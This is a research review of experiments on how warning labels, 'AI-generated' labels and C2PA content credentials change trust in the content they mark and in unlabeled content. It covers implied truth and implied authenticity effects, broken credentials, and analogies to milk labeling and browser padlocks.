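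Later work has made the direct effect of warnings much more certain. In a 2023 review, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, Martel and Rand concluded that labels reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread, by amounts that depend on the label and the content. Their 2024 paper, *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Labels cut belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing by 24.7%. Among those who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were still 12.9% and 16.7%.

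The labels in those experiments covered a high proportion of the false posts. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to a platform that labels one hoax in twenty, and they don't measure belief in unlabeled posts separately. The average label's effect falls between the 2020 results, in which Study 1's tags cut belief in false headlines by 15% and Study 2's stamps cut sharing by 46%. If the average label lowered belief by 27.6% and belief in untagged headlines rose no more than in Study 1, the break-even coverage would be about 13%. That may be too low, because people who take a warning more seriously also have reason to read more into its absence.

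Platforms have also relied on ordinary users for warnings. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter* (2024) compared labels attributed to AI, fact-checkers, a crowd of users and the platform itself. All four lowered trust in false posts, AI labels the most and platform labels the least, but not all of them reduced sharing. *Is Explanation the Cure* (2023) reports that earlier studies found similar effects on belief for labels from fact-checkers, algorithms and users.

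Labels with similar direct effects can have different spillovers, because spillovers depend on what readers think a missing label means. On X, users write and rate Community Notes, and a note appears on a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. A missing note can mean that nobody objected to the post, that people objected but nobody wrote a note, or that raters split along political lines over an accurate note. A reader who knows this should infer less from a missing note than from a missing tag in Study 2, where participants were told that coverage was 75%, but a reader who thinks volunteers check every post would infer more.

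Experiments also haven't established how long any spillover lasts. Participants in the 2020 studies answered within minutes of seeing the tags, and they judged headlines one after another, which few people do on Facebook. Pennycook and colleagues hoped that others would repeat the work on a real platform, and complained that Facebook released little of the data needed. The few studies of long-term effects that *Is Explanation the Cure* cites generally found that the effect of warnings fades with time. If trust in untagged stories fades at a different rate, the balance between gain and loss would change too.

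### Warnings that make people doubt true news

In the same experiment, Clayton and colleagues showed some participants a general warning about misleading articles before the headlines. The warning gave tips for spotting such articles but named no particular story, and was modeled on one that Facebook had put at the top of its News Feed. Among people who saw no tags, it lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 and belief in true ones by 0.12.

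The difference between those two figures was not statistically significant, so the general warning may have lowered belief in everything about equally. Even then, it would do most readers more harm than good, because whatever they read next is usually true, whereas a tag lowers belief in a story that fact-checkers have found false.

Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023), in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect*, studied this kind of doubt more directly. They had 1,305 Americans read a short article and then rate the credibility of four accurate news headlines. Some people read a false article about climate change or elites who secretly control the media. Others read the same article followed by a fact-check. A third group read a warning that misinformation was everywhere, and a control group read about the restoration of a painting.

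Both the false article and the warning lowered the credibility of the accurate headlines, but the false article followed by a fact-check did not. Van der Meer and colleagues suggest that the fact-check may have made the threat of misinformation less prominent, so people did not start expecting to be deceived. A fifth group, which read that misinformation is dangerous but fairly rare, rated the headlines about as credible as the control group did, and more credible than the group that read the warning did.

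Even specific fact-checks can lower belief in true claims. Survey experiments in 2022 tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each person in a treatment group saw two Facebook posts of one type, then rated three true and two false claims on a four-point scale. In the United States, fact-checks that named the politician or outlet behind a falsehood lowered ratings of false claims by 0.35 and of true claims by 0.11. In Poland, fact-checks that focused on the claim itself lowered ratings of false claims by 0.29 and of true claims by 0.16. None of the effects in Hong Kong was statistically significant.

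Those American fact-checks still left people better at telling true claims from false ones, because they reduced belief in the false claims much more than belief in the true ones. The literacy tips and the news coverage did not clearly have this benefit in any of the countries. A week later, both the benefit and the added doubt had disappeared among the American participants.

Clayton and colleagues mention a possible parallel with the tainted truth effect, in which eyewitnesses who are told they may have received misleading information sometimes overcorrect and reject details they really saw. A reader on guard against fake news may reject real news in the same way.

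### How both spillovers can happen at once

A general warning lowers belief in untagged headlines because it suggests that false stories are common, which changes what people believe before they look for a tag. Tagging some headlines raises belief in the others because people then treat the lack of a tag as evidence that a story is true.

Suppose a reader believes that half of all posts are false and that fact-checkers flag 30% of the false ones. An unflagged post then has a 0.59 chance of being genuine. If a news report convinces the reader that 60% of posts are false, the missing flag still raises the chance that a post is genuine, but only from 0.40 to 0.49. That is slightly below the 0.50 chance the reader would have given the post without knowing about the warnings or reading the report.

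Tags alone can cause both changes. A reader who sees "disputed" tags on six of 24 headlines learns that fact-checkers are checking headlines and that at least a quarter of the list is probably false. If that is more than the reader expected, they may become warier of the other 18 headlines, even while giving those headlines some credit for being untagged. An experiment that compares belief in untagged headlines with and without tags on other headlines measures only the sum of the two effects. A result near zero, like the one in Clayton and colleagues' study, could mean that neither effect occurred or that they roughly cancelled out.

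The same study provides some evidence that the general warning and the tags interact. The warning lowered belief in true headlines by 0.12 when there were no tags. When "Rated false" tags were also present, the drop disappeared, and people who saw both the warning and the tags rated true headlines about 0.05 higher than people who saw neither. The pattern with "Disputed" tags was similar but not statistically significant. Perhaps the warning made people suspicious of headlines in general, and the tags then directed that suspicion toward the tagged ones.

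On a platform, the balance would depend on how often people encounter each kind of message. Van der Meer and colleagues cite estimates that false information makes up less than 1% of what people see in the news, while public discussion of the threat is constant. A person who hears about fake news every day and sees a tag once a month may well doubt true stories more than they trust untagged ones. To find out, researchers would need to ask people separately how many of the stories they see are false and how many of the false ones they think fact-checkers catch.

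## "AI-generated" labels on some images

A missing fact-check warning can directly suggest that a headline is true. A missing AI label can only indirectly suggest that a claim is true, because the viewer has to conclude that the image is probably a real photograph and then assume that claims beside real photographs are true more often than claims beside AI images.

The extra assumption can greatly weaken the effect. Suppose half the images in a feed came from AI and half of those carry a label. By the same arithmetic as for warnings, the chance that an unlabeled image is a photograph rises from 0.50 to 0.67. If 60% of the claims beside photographs are true, compared with 40% of those beside AI images, the chance that an unlabeled post makes a true claim rises only from 0.50 to 0.53. The second increase equals the first multiplied by the gap between the two truth rates, here 20 percentage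 points. If there is no gap, a missing label should not change belief in the claim.

Labeling some AI-generated images could make unlabeled images look more real while hardly changing what people believe about the captions. To test this, researchers have to ask people about the image and the caption's claim separately.

### Did the event in the picture happen?

Pawelczyk and colleagues asked 877 German Instagram users whether the events shown in 12 posts had really happened. Six posts showed news photographs. The other six showed images made or altered with AI that had already circulated online, such as one of Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring after his fight with Jake Paul. A control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random for each participant, carried a label. The label read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading"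 for the other.

The "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels each lowered ratings of the images that carried them by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 0.27 standard deviations for "AI-generated" (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.42) and 0.28 for "Misleading" (0.17 to 0.39). Once participants had seen a label, they rated unlabeled images 0.019 higher, or 0.057 standard deviations (0.014 to 0.100). This implied authenticity effect was about a fifth the size of the direct effect, compared with roughly a third in the 2020 headline experiments.

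The increase was 0.024 for real photographs, which was statistically significant, and 0.011 for unlabeled AI images, which was not. The difference between the two increases was not significant either, and the researchers say they had too few participants to tell whether only the real photographs gained, which would be good news.

Both increases are much smaller than a well-informed viewer's would have been. Labels covered half of the AI images, so a missing label should have doubled the odds that an image was real. Participants rated the real photographs at about 0.63 on average and the unlabeled AI images at about 0.27. If those ratings are read as probabilities, doubling the odds would have raised them to 0.77 and 0.43. The actual increases are consistent with people believing that labels covered only 5% to 10% of AI images. Participants weren't told the coverage, and some may have ignored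 the labels.

The break-even coverage is 11% with a gain of 0.011 for each unlabeled AI image and a loss of about 0.09 for each labeled one. It is 17% with the overall gain of 0.019. As with the headline experiments, both figures depend on the gain staying the same when labels become rare. Pawelczyk and colleagues are wary of judging labels by the ratio of the two effects, because even a small rise in belief could do real harm across a large amount of unlabeled misinformation. The break-even figure accounts for the number of unlabeled images but not for differences in how harmful they are. A platform that labels mostly harmless AI art and misses political fakes could therefore do damage even with coverage well above 17%.

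The participants were also well educated and young, with an average age of 31 and only 20 people aged 55 or older. They rated their internet skills highly.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Partial labeling made the unlabeled content seem more authentic, an effect in the same direction as the German study's. Finding this with over ten times as many participants makes it less likely that the German result was a fluke.

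Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found a smaller effect. They examined whether seeing labeled AI images made people more likely to think that later, unlabeled AI images were made by humans. The total effect was close to zero, which fits the small and uncertain gain for unlabeled AI images in Germany. They attribute this to two effects that cancelled out: the missing label made an image seem more authentic, but having seen labeled images made people more suspicious in general. Fact-check warnings may produce the same opposing effects. The near-zero total is more secure than this explanation, because an experiment that randomly assigns labels measures the total directly, while separating it into two opposing effects usually takes further assumptions about how one belief leads to another.

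There is little other evidence that AI labels make people more suspicious of other content. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. A note that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 4.1% of the scale, but did not make readers more concerned about misinformation in online news. One note under one article may be too little to change a general attitude. A person could also become warier of the next picture in a feed without becoming more worried about the news as a whole.

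### Is the claim true?

People can believe a label about a message's origin without changing their opinion of its claim. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was.

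*From AI labels to trust* and *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust*, both from 2026, report experiments in which labels made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but did not significantly change trust in them or willingness to share them. Sanderson and colleagues found that labels on political images changed beliefs about who had made the images but not about whether they were true.

Other studies did find that labels affect belief in the claim. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, labels on AI images lowered belief in the posts, even when the claims were true. This disagreement matters for unlabeled posts too, because if a label doesn't change belief in a claim, there is little reason to expect its absence to do so.

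Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, separated the origin of an image from the truth of its claim most thoroughly. They showed 1,354 people from the United States and the European Union 24 posts, six for each combination of real or AI image and true or false claim. One post used an AI image to illustrate the true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*. Another paired a real photograph with the false claim that a previously unknown species had been found in Chernobyl. Participants said whether they believed each claim. Half of the claims were true for each kind of image, so knowing an image's origin did not help in judging the claim.

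A control group saw no labels. A labeling group saw "AI-Generated" on all 12 AI images and on none of the 12 real photographs. A mislabeling group saw the label on only eight of the AI images and also on four of the photographs.

The researchers tested three rival hypotheses about what labels do:

- Labels remind people to think about truth, so they judge every post more accurately.
- Labels make people think harder about the posts that carry them, so they judge only those posts more accurately.
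- People rely on the label itself, taking it as a sign that the claim is false and its absence as a sign that the claim is true.

The results fit the third hypothesis best. The table compares the control group with the other two groups combined. The changes are approximate and were calculated from the odds ratios in the researchers' statistical model.

| Image | Claim | Expected change if people rely on labels | Change in correct answers |
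|---|---|---|---|
| AI | False | More correct | Up about 3 points |
| AI | True | Fewer correct | Down about 5 points |
| Real photograph | False | Fewer correct | Down about 3 points |
| Real photograph | True | More correct | Up about 1 point (not significant) |

Höltervennhoff and colleagues also calculated sensitivity, a measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones. The share of correct answers can't show this alone, because it also depends on how willing people are to believe things. In a list that is half true, someone who rejects everything gets half the answers right without telling anything apart. Sensitivity, written d′, compares the share of true claims a person believes (H) with the share of false claims the same person believes (F):

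d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often has a sensitivity of 0, and someone who believes 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones has a sensitivity of about 1.

Average sensitivity was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the groups with labels. Given participants' general reluctance to believe the posts, this drop is roughly equivalent to going from believing 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones to believing 40% and 25%. It was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Under the third hypothesis, sensitivity should not have dropped, because the gains and losses from relying on labels would balance. The drop is weak evidence that labels made people worse judges overall, compared with how strongly the pattern in the table supports the claim that people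 relied on labels.

The drop for false claims beside real photographs is the spillover, and labeling more AI images would not fix it. Every AI image in the labeling group already had a label, so anyone who took an unlabeled image for a real photograph was right. The mistake was to treat a real photograph as support for its caption. If fact-checkers caught every false headline, none would go unmarked. But labeling every AI image would still leave real photographs with false captions unmarked.

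The experiment may make this reasoning look worse than it is. If AI images on real platforms accompany false claims more often than photographs do, a missing label is some evidence that a claim is true. The posts that paired AI images with true claims were also somewhat artificial, because the researchers couldn't find enough of them and rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer two explanations for the spillover. People may think the platform labels all false content, which would be an implied truth effect based on a misreading of the label. Or the labels may draw attention to AI and away from older tricks such as putting a real photograph in the wrong context. An implied truth effect should have raised belief in true claims beside photographs too, but that increase was small and not significant. This slightly favors the second explanation,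 though the difference between one point and three could easily be chance.

The results from the mislabeling group are weaker evidence of spillover than they may seem. People in that group believed claims beside AI images more often than people in the labeling group did, whether the claims were true or false. The researchers conclude that when a feed contains labels, people are more likely to fall for false claims beside unlabeled AI images. But the labeling group saw a label on every AI image, and the mislabeling group saw one on only two-thirds of them. Fewer labels would be enough to produce the difference, even if nobody drew any conclusion from a missing one. Detecting an implied truth effect here would require comparing the unlabeled AI images with the same images in the control group.

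Participants' answers show how hard it is to judge label coverage from a feed. When the researchers asked afterwards, 72% of the mislabeling group thought they had seen AI images without a label. So did 67% of the labeling group, who had seen none. The question itself may have suggested the idea, but the answers barely differed between complete coverage and coverage of two-thirds.

In earlier focus groups with 18 people, many participants named automatic detection when asked how platforms might find AI images. The researchers suspect that users overestimate how widely platforms use it. Users who do would also overestimate what share of AI images get labeled, unlike the skeptical survey participants.

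Lin and Zhang (2026) had 433 people judge the credibility of science posts, varying whether the posts were true and whether they had AI labels. The labels lowered the credibility of correct posts and, unexpectedly, raised that of false ones. But every participant saw both labeled and unlabeled posts. Without a group that saw no labels, the experiment can't show whether labeling some posts changed how people judged the unlabeled ones. Any such spillover would have distorted the measured effect of the labels, because the unlabeled posts served as the baseline.

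### Why a study of headlines found no spillover

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, looked for the same spillover in text and did not find it. In their first study, 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, with equal numbers of true and false headlines from each. One group saw labels on all the AI-written headlines and another saw labels on half of them. Ratings of unlabeled headlines did not change significantly in either group. The second study, with about 3,000 Americans and Britons, labeled every AI-written headline. Ratings of unlabeled headlines, averaged across accuracy and willingness to share, rose by an estimated 0.04 points on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.11).

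This is consistent with the German result. An increase of 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 0.10 points on a six-point scale, which is still inside the German study's interval. The direct effect in that study was also smaller. The label lowered ratings of labeled headlines by only 0.11 points, and a spillover a fifth that size would be 0.02 points, far too little for the study to detect.

In the first study, one group saw the label "False" on every false headline. This lowered ratings more than three times as much as the AI label did, yet ratings of the unlabeled true headlines did not rise significantly either. Since the experiment did not detect a spillover from "False" labels, it was unlikely to detect one from AI labels, which is another reason for caution.

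Text and images may still differ, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest. A photograph is evidence of an event because a camera was there, and an AI image provides no such evidence. A headline can be right or wrong whoever wrote it. A missing AI label should therefore matter more for an image than for a headline. The headlines in these studies came with pictures, but the second study's label referred only to the text. None of the experiments compared text and images directly.

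Readers' assumptions about the label matter too. In the second study, Altay and Gilardi told some participants that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had polished the style, and told others that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. The label had no significant effect with either definition. People who got no definition reacted much like those told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. If "AI-generated" can mean light editing, the label's absence is only a weak endorsement of an article.

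Altay and Gilardi tested both partial and complete labeling, so the share of headlines with labels does not explain the difference. In the second study, they told participants that any AI-written headline would have a label, so participants did not have to guess whether labeling was complete. The labels did not significantly change trust in news or journalists, so there is little sign that general suspicion cancelled out a spillover. The simplest explanation is that any effect on headlines was too small to detect in these studies.

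### "AI-generated" or "Misleading"

The wording of a label could change what people conclude when it is missing. If a feed labels some images "AI-generated", an image without the label is more likely to be a photograph. If the label is "Misleading", its absence could suggest that someone checked the post and found nothing wrong, much like a missing fact-check warning.

The best evidence on label wording covers only the labeled posts. Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans misleading AI images in two experiments. Each person saw a single post, so a label could not affect how they judged unlabeled posts. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The effect of "AI-Generated" was statistically different from that of "Manipulated" but not from that of "False".

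The second experiment combined the two approaches. On average, adding a notice that AI had generated the image lowered belief in the claim by 0.18 standard deviations and the credibility of the image by 0.23. Adding a warning that the image could mislead people lowered them by 0.14 and 0.11. A label with both messages had a sizable effect, lowering them by 0.34 and 0.38, though neither message increased the other's effect. The AI notice alone did little to reduce people's stated willingness to share or like the post.

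In Germany, by contrast, Pawelczyk and colleagues found practically no difference between the "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels (p = 0.95). They interpret this as people treating any label as a general sign to be careful, without thinking about its exact meaning. A simpler possible explanation is that both groups learned the image came from AI, because the text under the word "Misleading" stated that the post contained AI-generated media and might mislead. The study therefore compared a notice of origin with a label that combined origin and harm.

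Pawelczyk and colleagues expected the "Misleading" label to raise belief in unlabeled images more than the "AI-generated" label would. But they combined the two label groups when they estimated the spillover, and compared the labels only on images that carried them. It is still unknown whether stronger wording also makes a missing label more reassuring. If it does, switching from "AI-generated" to "Misleading" would make each label more useful but also increase the harm from each image a platform fails to label.

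### Surveys and real feeds

All of these results come from surveys or similar experiments, and no field experiment on a live platform seems to have measured the implied authenticity effect. Participants judged posts that researchers had chosen. In the main image experiments, half the images were AI-generated, and participants knew they would have to say whether an event had happened or a claim was true. As in the headline studies, participants were probably more alert than people scrolling through a feed, many of whom may never notice the labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues have run two follow-up eye-tracking studies to see whether people scrolling overlook labels or see them without taking in their meaning.

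If people overlook most labels, the survey estimates are too high. They could also be too low, because someone who sees labels on Instagram every day for a year has far more chance to start relying on them than a survey participant who sees three in ten minutes. A platform could measure the effect by hiding AI labels from a random group of users for several months, then asking both them and other users about the same unlabeled images.

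## Real content without credentials

Warnings and AI labels go on content that somebody has reason to question. A content credential can also go on a real photograph as evidence that it is authentic, which raises the concern that people will doubt real photographs without one.

This reverse effect depends on several steps. Camera makers and news organizations start attaching credentials to real photographs, and apps start showing those credentials. Viewers come to expect a credential on anything genuine. When they see a genuine photograph without one, they notice that it is missing and trust the photograph less. If any of these steps fails, the missing credential doesn't reduce their trust.

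How much doubt a missing credential should cause depends on how many real photographs the viewer expects to have one. Most of the doubt comes only when the viewer expects nearly all real photographs to have credentials. Suppose a viewer thinks that 90% of the photographs in a news feed are real and that fakes never carry a credential. If they expect 2% of real photographs to have credentials, a missing one barely changes their confidence that a given photograph is real. If they expect 50%, their confidence falls from 90% to 82%, and if they expect 90%, it falls to 47%.

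Viewers may come to expect credentials before coverage, the share of real photographs that have them, is high enough to justify it. By Bayes' rule, credentials lower average belief in real photographs, including those with credentials, if true coverage is less than the coverage a viewer assumes multiplied by the viewer's starting belief that a picture is real. For example, a viewer who starts at 90% and assumes 50% coverage will believe real photographs less than before, on average, unless at least 45% of them have credentials. The loss is small when the viewer assumes low coverage. If the same viewer assumes 20% coverage and true coverage is 5%, average belief drops only from 90% to 88%.

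Readers can also expect credentials from one source but not from others. A reader who knows that a certain newspaper signs all its pictures has good reason to question an unsigned picture published under its name, even if hardly anyone else signs anything. This doubt is useful because it could expose a forgery.

### Missing, incomplete and invalid credentials

A picture without a credential either never had one or has lost it. An incomplete credential has a gap in its record, typically because someone edited the file in a program that doesn't support the C2PA standard. An invalid credential fails the software's checks, which is supposed to mean that someone tampered with the credential or the file.

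A missing credential is weak evidence that a picture is fake as long as few real pictures have one. The steps recorded in an incomplete credential may still be accurate, but the missing steps could be anything from a crop to a montage. An invalid credential deserves more suspicion, though it can have an innocent cause. Golaszewski and colleagues found that credentials can stop working within months, partly because certificates expire. One picture from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

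Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested how people react to broken credentials. They showed 595 people in the United States and the United Kingdom a mock Twitter feed of nine posts, seven with pictures and two with videos. Participants rated on five-point scales how far they agreed with a claim about each picture or video and how much they trusted it to give reliable information. They then rated the same posts again with a credential icon on each. Clicking the icon opened a panel showing who had made and edited the file.

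About half of the participants saw nine credentials that all looked normal. The rest saw two of the nine marked incomplete and two marked invalid. The researchers didn't explain these words, because platforms often launch new labels without explaining them. The table shows how ratings of honest posts (those whose claim was true) changed between the two rounds.

| Credential on an honest post | Change in trust | Change in agreement with the true claim |
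|---|---|---|
| Normal, like all the others in the feed | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Normal, in a feed with some broken ones | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 |

Everybody saw the feed without credentials first, so part of these changes could come from seeing a post twice. Comparing people who saw the same article with an intact or a broken credential avoids that problem and gives much the same results. Trust in one real news article was 0.48 points lower when its credential was marked "incomplete" than when it was intact, and trust in another was 1.13 points lower when its credential was marked "invalid".

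The figures for the article marked invalid imply that average agreement with its claim fell from about 3.8 to 2.6. That is below the middle of the scale, so on average people disbelieved a true claim about an unaltered news picture. However, each result for an honest post with a broken credential comes from a single article, and the drop might be larger or smaller for other pictures.

Broken credentials were less useful for judging the deceptive posts. Marking a spliced picture "incomplete" made no significant difference, perhaps because the panel already disclosed the splicing. An "invalid" mark did lower belief in a misleading video, but a mark that lowers belief in both true and false posts is of limited help in telling them apart.

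Feng and colleagues think people confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the image. One participant liked how the icon changed color when there could be a problem with the image, although the color only indicated a problem with the record. Another wanted to replace "incomplete credentials" with something like "unreliable source". Participants rated their understanding of the icons 4.1 out of 5 on average, so few seem to have been aware of any confusion.

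In a small spillover effect, posts with normal credentials also gained 0.08 points more trust and 0.09 points more agreement when some other posts in the feed had broken credentials. This resembles the implied truth effect, with the labels "incomplete" and "invalid" acting as the warnings.

Every post in the second round had a credential of some kind, so the experiment provides much more evidence about broken credentials than about missing ones. An incomplete or invalid credential has its own icon and, in some versions, its own word, while a missing credential shows nothing on the screen. Damaging a real photograph's credential might therefore discredit the photograph more effectively than removing the credential would. Feng and colleagues warn that malicious actors could introduce gaps on purpose. Young and colleagues call attempts to make real content look synthetic, or synthetic content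 look real, "reversal attacks".

### Experiments with missing credentials

A much larger experiment did include pictures with no credential. For *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues surveyed 6,114 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Norway in late 2024. Each person saw three article previews from a news outlet with high public trust, such as BBC News, and three from one with low public trust, such as *The Sun*. The pictures from each outlet came with one of four displays: no credential, a small credentials logo, the logo with details such as the source and date, or a full panel that also described the checks and edits.

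Trust in an outlet averaged 3.9 on a seven-point scale when its pictures had no credential. The logo alone raised trust by 0.13, the version with source details by 0.29 and the full panel by 0.50. With the same three versions, the perceived credibility of the pictures rose by 0.09, 0.54 and 0.77. Outlets that people trusted less to begin with gained slightly more.

These gaps could come from credentials helping the outlets that had them, from missing credentials hurting the others, or from both. The study was designed so that anyone who saw one outlet without credentials saw the other with them, so it had no planned control group that saw none. By mistake, some participants got the same display for both outlets, and those who saw no credentials on either form an accidental control group. If they rated the outlets higher than people who saw credentials on only one, that would be a sign of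 the reverse effect. Trattner and colleagues don't report this comparison, but others could make it with the data they have shared.

Another experiment used a photo credit instead of a cryptographic record. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) had 2,870 British adults read an article about protests in California. Some saw a real news agency photograph, with or without the agency's credit line. Others saw an AI-generated copy of the scene, with or without a label. Afterwards, everyone had to say whether the image was AI-generated, with no "unsure" option.

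Without the credit, 47.2% of people thought the real photograph came from AI, compared with 42.9% with the credit. If the four groups were about equal in size, that 4.3-point gap could easily be chance. For the unlabeled AI picture, the figure was 45.8%, so people were close to guessing. Nearly half doubted the uncredited real photograph in a survey where nobody had seen other pictures with credits.

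Even when the photograph was real, people who thought it was AI-generated rated the outlet about 10 percentage points lower and were less likely, by a similar margin, to sign up for its newsletter. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the picture drive people's behavior. They may be right, but they randomized the pictures, not the beliefs, and people who already distrust an outlet may be quicker to call its pictures fake.

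"Human-made" labels have had mixed results. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, found that raters who couldn't tell human from AI writing strongly preferred text labeled "Human Generated" to text labeled "AI Generated", even when the researchers had swapped the labels. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, by contrast, a policy message was about as persuasive without a label as with one naming a human expert as the author. Raters in the first study were comparing one label with another, while readers in the second saw only a single message.

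None of these experiments compared responses to the same unmarked picture in a feed where other pictures had credentials and in a feed where none did. Pennycook and colleagues used this kind of comparison to measure the implied truth effect, but no equivalent experiment has yet tested the reverse effect for credentials.

### Ordinary milk

Consumer researchers have measured something similar with milk. Many American dairy farmers have given their cows rBST, a synthetic hormone that increases milk production. It has no known side effects in people, according to a summary from the University of Delaware. Some producers sell milk labeled rBST-free, and others sell organic milk.

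*Does Production Labeling Stigmatize Conventional Milk?* (Kanter, Messer and Kaiser, 2009) reports an experiment in which introducing rBST-free and organic milk made people less willing to buy conventional milk. The only change was that people now knew about an alternative whose label implied that something was wrong with conventional milk.

Kanter and colleagues note that producers as a group can lose from this, because the conventional product has much more of the market than the new one. The same arithmetic applies to photographs. If credentials raise belief by eight points for real photographs that have them and lower it by one point for those that don't, average belief in real photographs falls unless more than 11% of them have credentials.

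Sales data suggest a weaker effect. Foltz and Dhar studied five years of milk purchases in 12 metropolitan markets. According to a University of Wisconsin–Madison summary, buyers paid up to $1.50 a gallon more for rBST-free milk and up to $3 more for organic milk, but standard milk became only 2 cents a gallon cheaper, which the summary attributes to competition. However, prices can understate stigma, because people who come to dislike standard milk may stop buying it, while those who never minded rBST keep its price up.

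Milk also differs from photographs in ways that probably make the effect stronger for milk. An rBST-free label may be the first a shopper has heard of hormones in milk, in which case it raises a worry about all milk while showing which cartons are free of that worry. Most people have already heard of AI fakes, so they learn less from a credential. An unlabeled carton is also quite likely to come from a farm that might use the hormone, whereas nearly all real photographs still lack credentials, so a missing credential is almost no evidence that a photograph is fake.

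Shoppers also see the two kinds of milk side by side, and comparison seems to matter in judgments about AI. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people how much they trusted Airbnb hosts after reading their profiles. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, report that all the profiles were human-written, and that telling people AI had written one lowered their trust only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. Jakesch and colleagues called this the Replicant Effect and found it both for profiles labeled as AI-written and for those people suspected were AI-written.

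If AI authorship were simply a bad sign about a host, it should have counted against the host in every set. Instead, people seem to have rated the suspicious profiles lower because others looked better. People could judge photographs without credentials the same way, and such comparisons may explain why "TRUE" stamps on some headlines reduced sharing of unstamped ones to below the control group's level. But Airbnb profiles are text, and participants were judging whether to trust a person, so this is only indirect evidence about news pictures.

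### Whether anyone notices

In a feed, viewers have to notice a missing label by themselves, and research on web browsers suggests that most won't. A missing label is easy to spot on a shelf because the next carton has one.

Browsers long showed a padlock and other signs when a connection was encrypted. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 bank customers to carry out ordinary tasks on a banking website and removed those signs. No participant withheld a password because the signs were missing. The researchers then removed a picture that customers choose to help them recognize the bank's real site. Of the 25 people using their own accounts, 23 still entered their passwords.

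Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, ran a field experiment in Google's Chrome browser. Chrome used to display a company's name beside the web address if its site had an "extended validation" certificate, which requires the issuer to check the company's legal identity. When the researchers hid the name from some users, they found no meaningful change in how people behaved on those sites.

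Bank customers had money at stake and had been seeing padlocks for years. Someone scrolling past a photograph has much less reason to look for a missing symbol. In Feng and colleagues' study, a couple of participants said they would have missed even the icons that were present if the researchers hadn't shown them the design beforehand. Mitrevska and colleagues tracked the eyes of 30 people looking at portraits labeled "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or nothing. The labels drew an early response in the brain and changed how people's eyes moved over the picture, but when a label is missing, there is nothing to look at.

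Google eventually stopped relying on people to notice a missing padlock. From July 2018, Chrome marked every unencrypted page "Not secure", and that September it dropped the word "Secure" from encrypted ones. In 2023 it replaced the padlock with a neutral icon, after Google's research found that only 11% of people correctly understood what the padlock meant. Many thought it meant a site was trustworthy, a mistake similar to taking an intact credential as proof that a caption is true.

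Chrome could switch to marking unencrypted sites because most traffic was already encrypted. When Google announced the "Not secure" notice in February 2018, the share was more than 68% for Chrome on both Windows and Android. If 5% of real photographs have credentials, a similar notice would appear on the other 95% as well as on the fakes. Few people notice missing credentials now, but they would see a warning on ordinary pictures. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) lists how missing credentials are treated among the design choices that affect how people interpret credentials.

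The browser research suggests that the reverse effect will be weak among people scrolling through feeds, as long as apps show nothing when a credential is missing. It should be stronger among people who check pictures for work, such as photo editors, fact-checkers, insurers and lawyers. There are fewer of them, but they help decide which pictures the public sees and which count as evidence.

### Who lacks credentials

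Real photographs often lack credentials for reasons unrelated to honesty. Most cameras and phones in use can't create them, and many platforms remove them. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit which found that Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube commonly stripped provenance signals from uploads.

Even a device that creates credentials may not be secure enough to make them trustworthy. Young and colleagues argue that a conventional camera without an internet connection can't provide high-confidence provenance and that trustworthy signing requires a secure enclave, a protected area of the device's hardware. Since version 2.3, C2PA's rules have distinguished security levels for signing certificates, and the report recommends that checking tools show viewers the difference. That would help expose forgeries like the AI image that someone got a Nikon camera to sign, but it would also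 sort honest photographers' images by how secure their equipment is.

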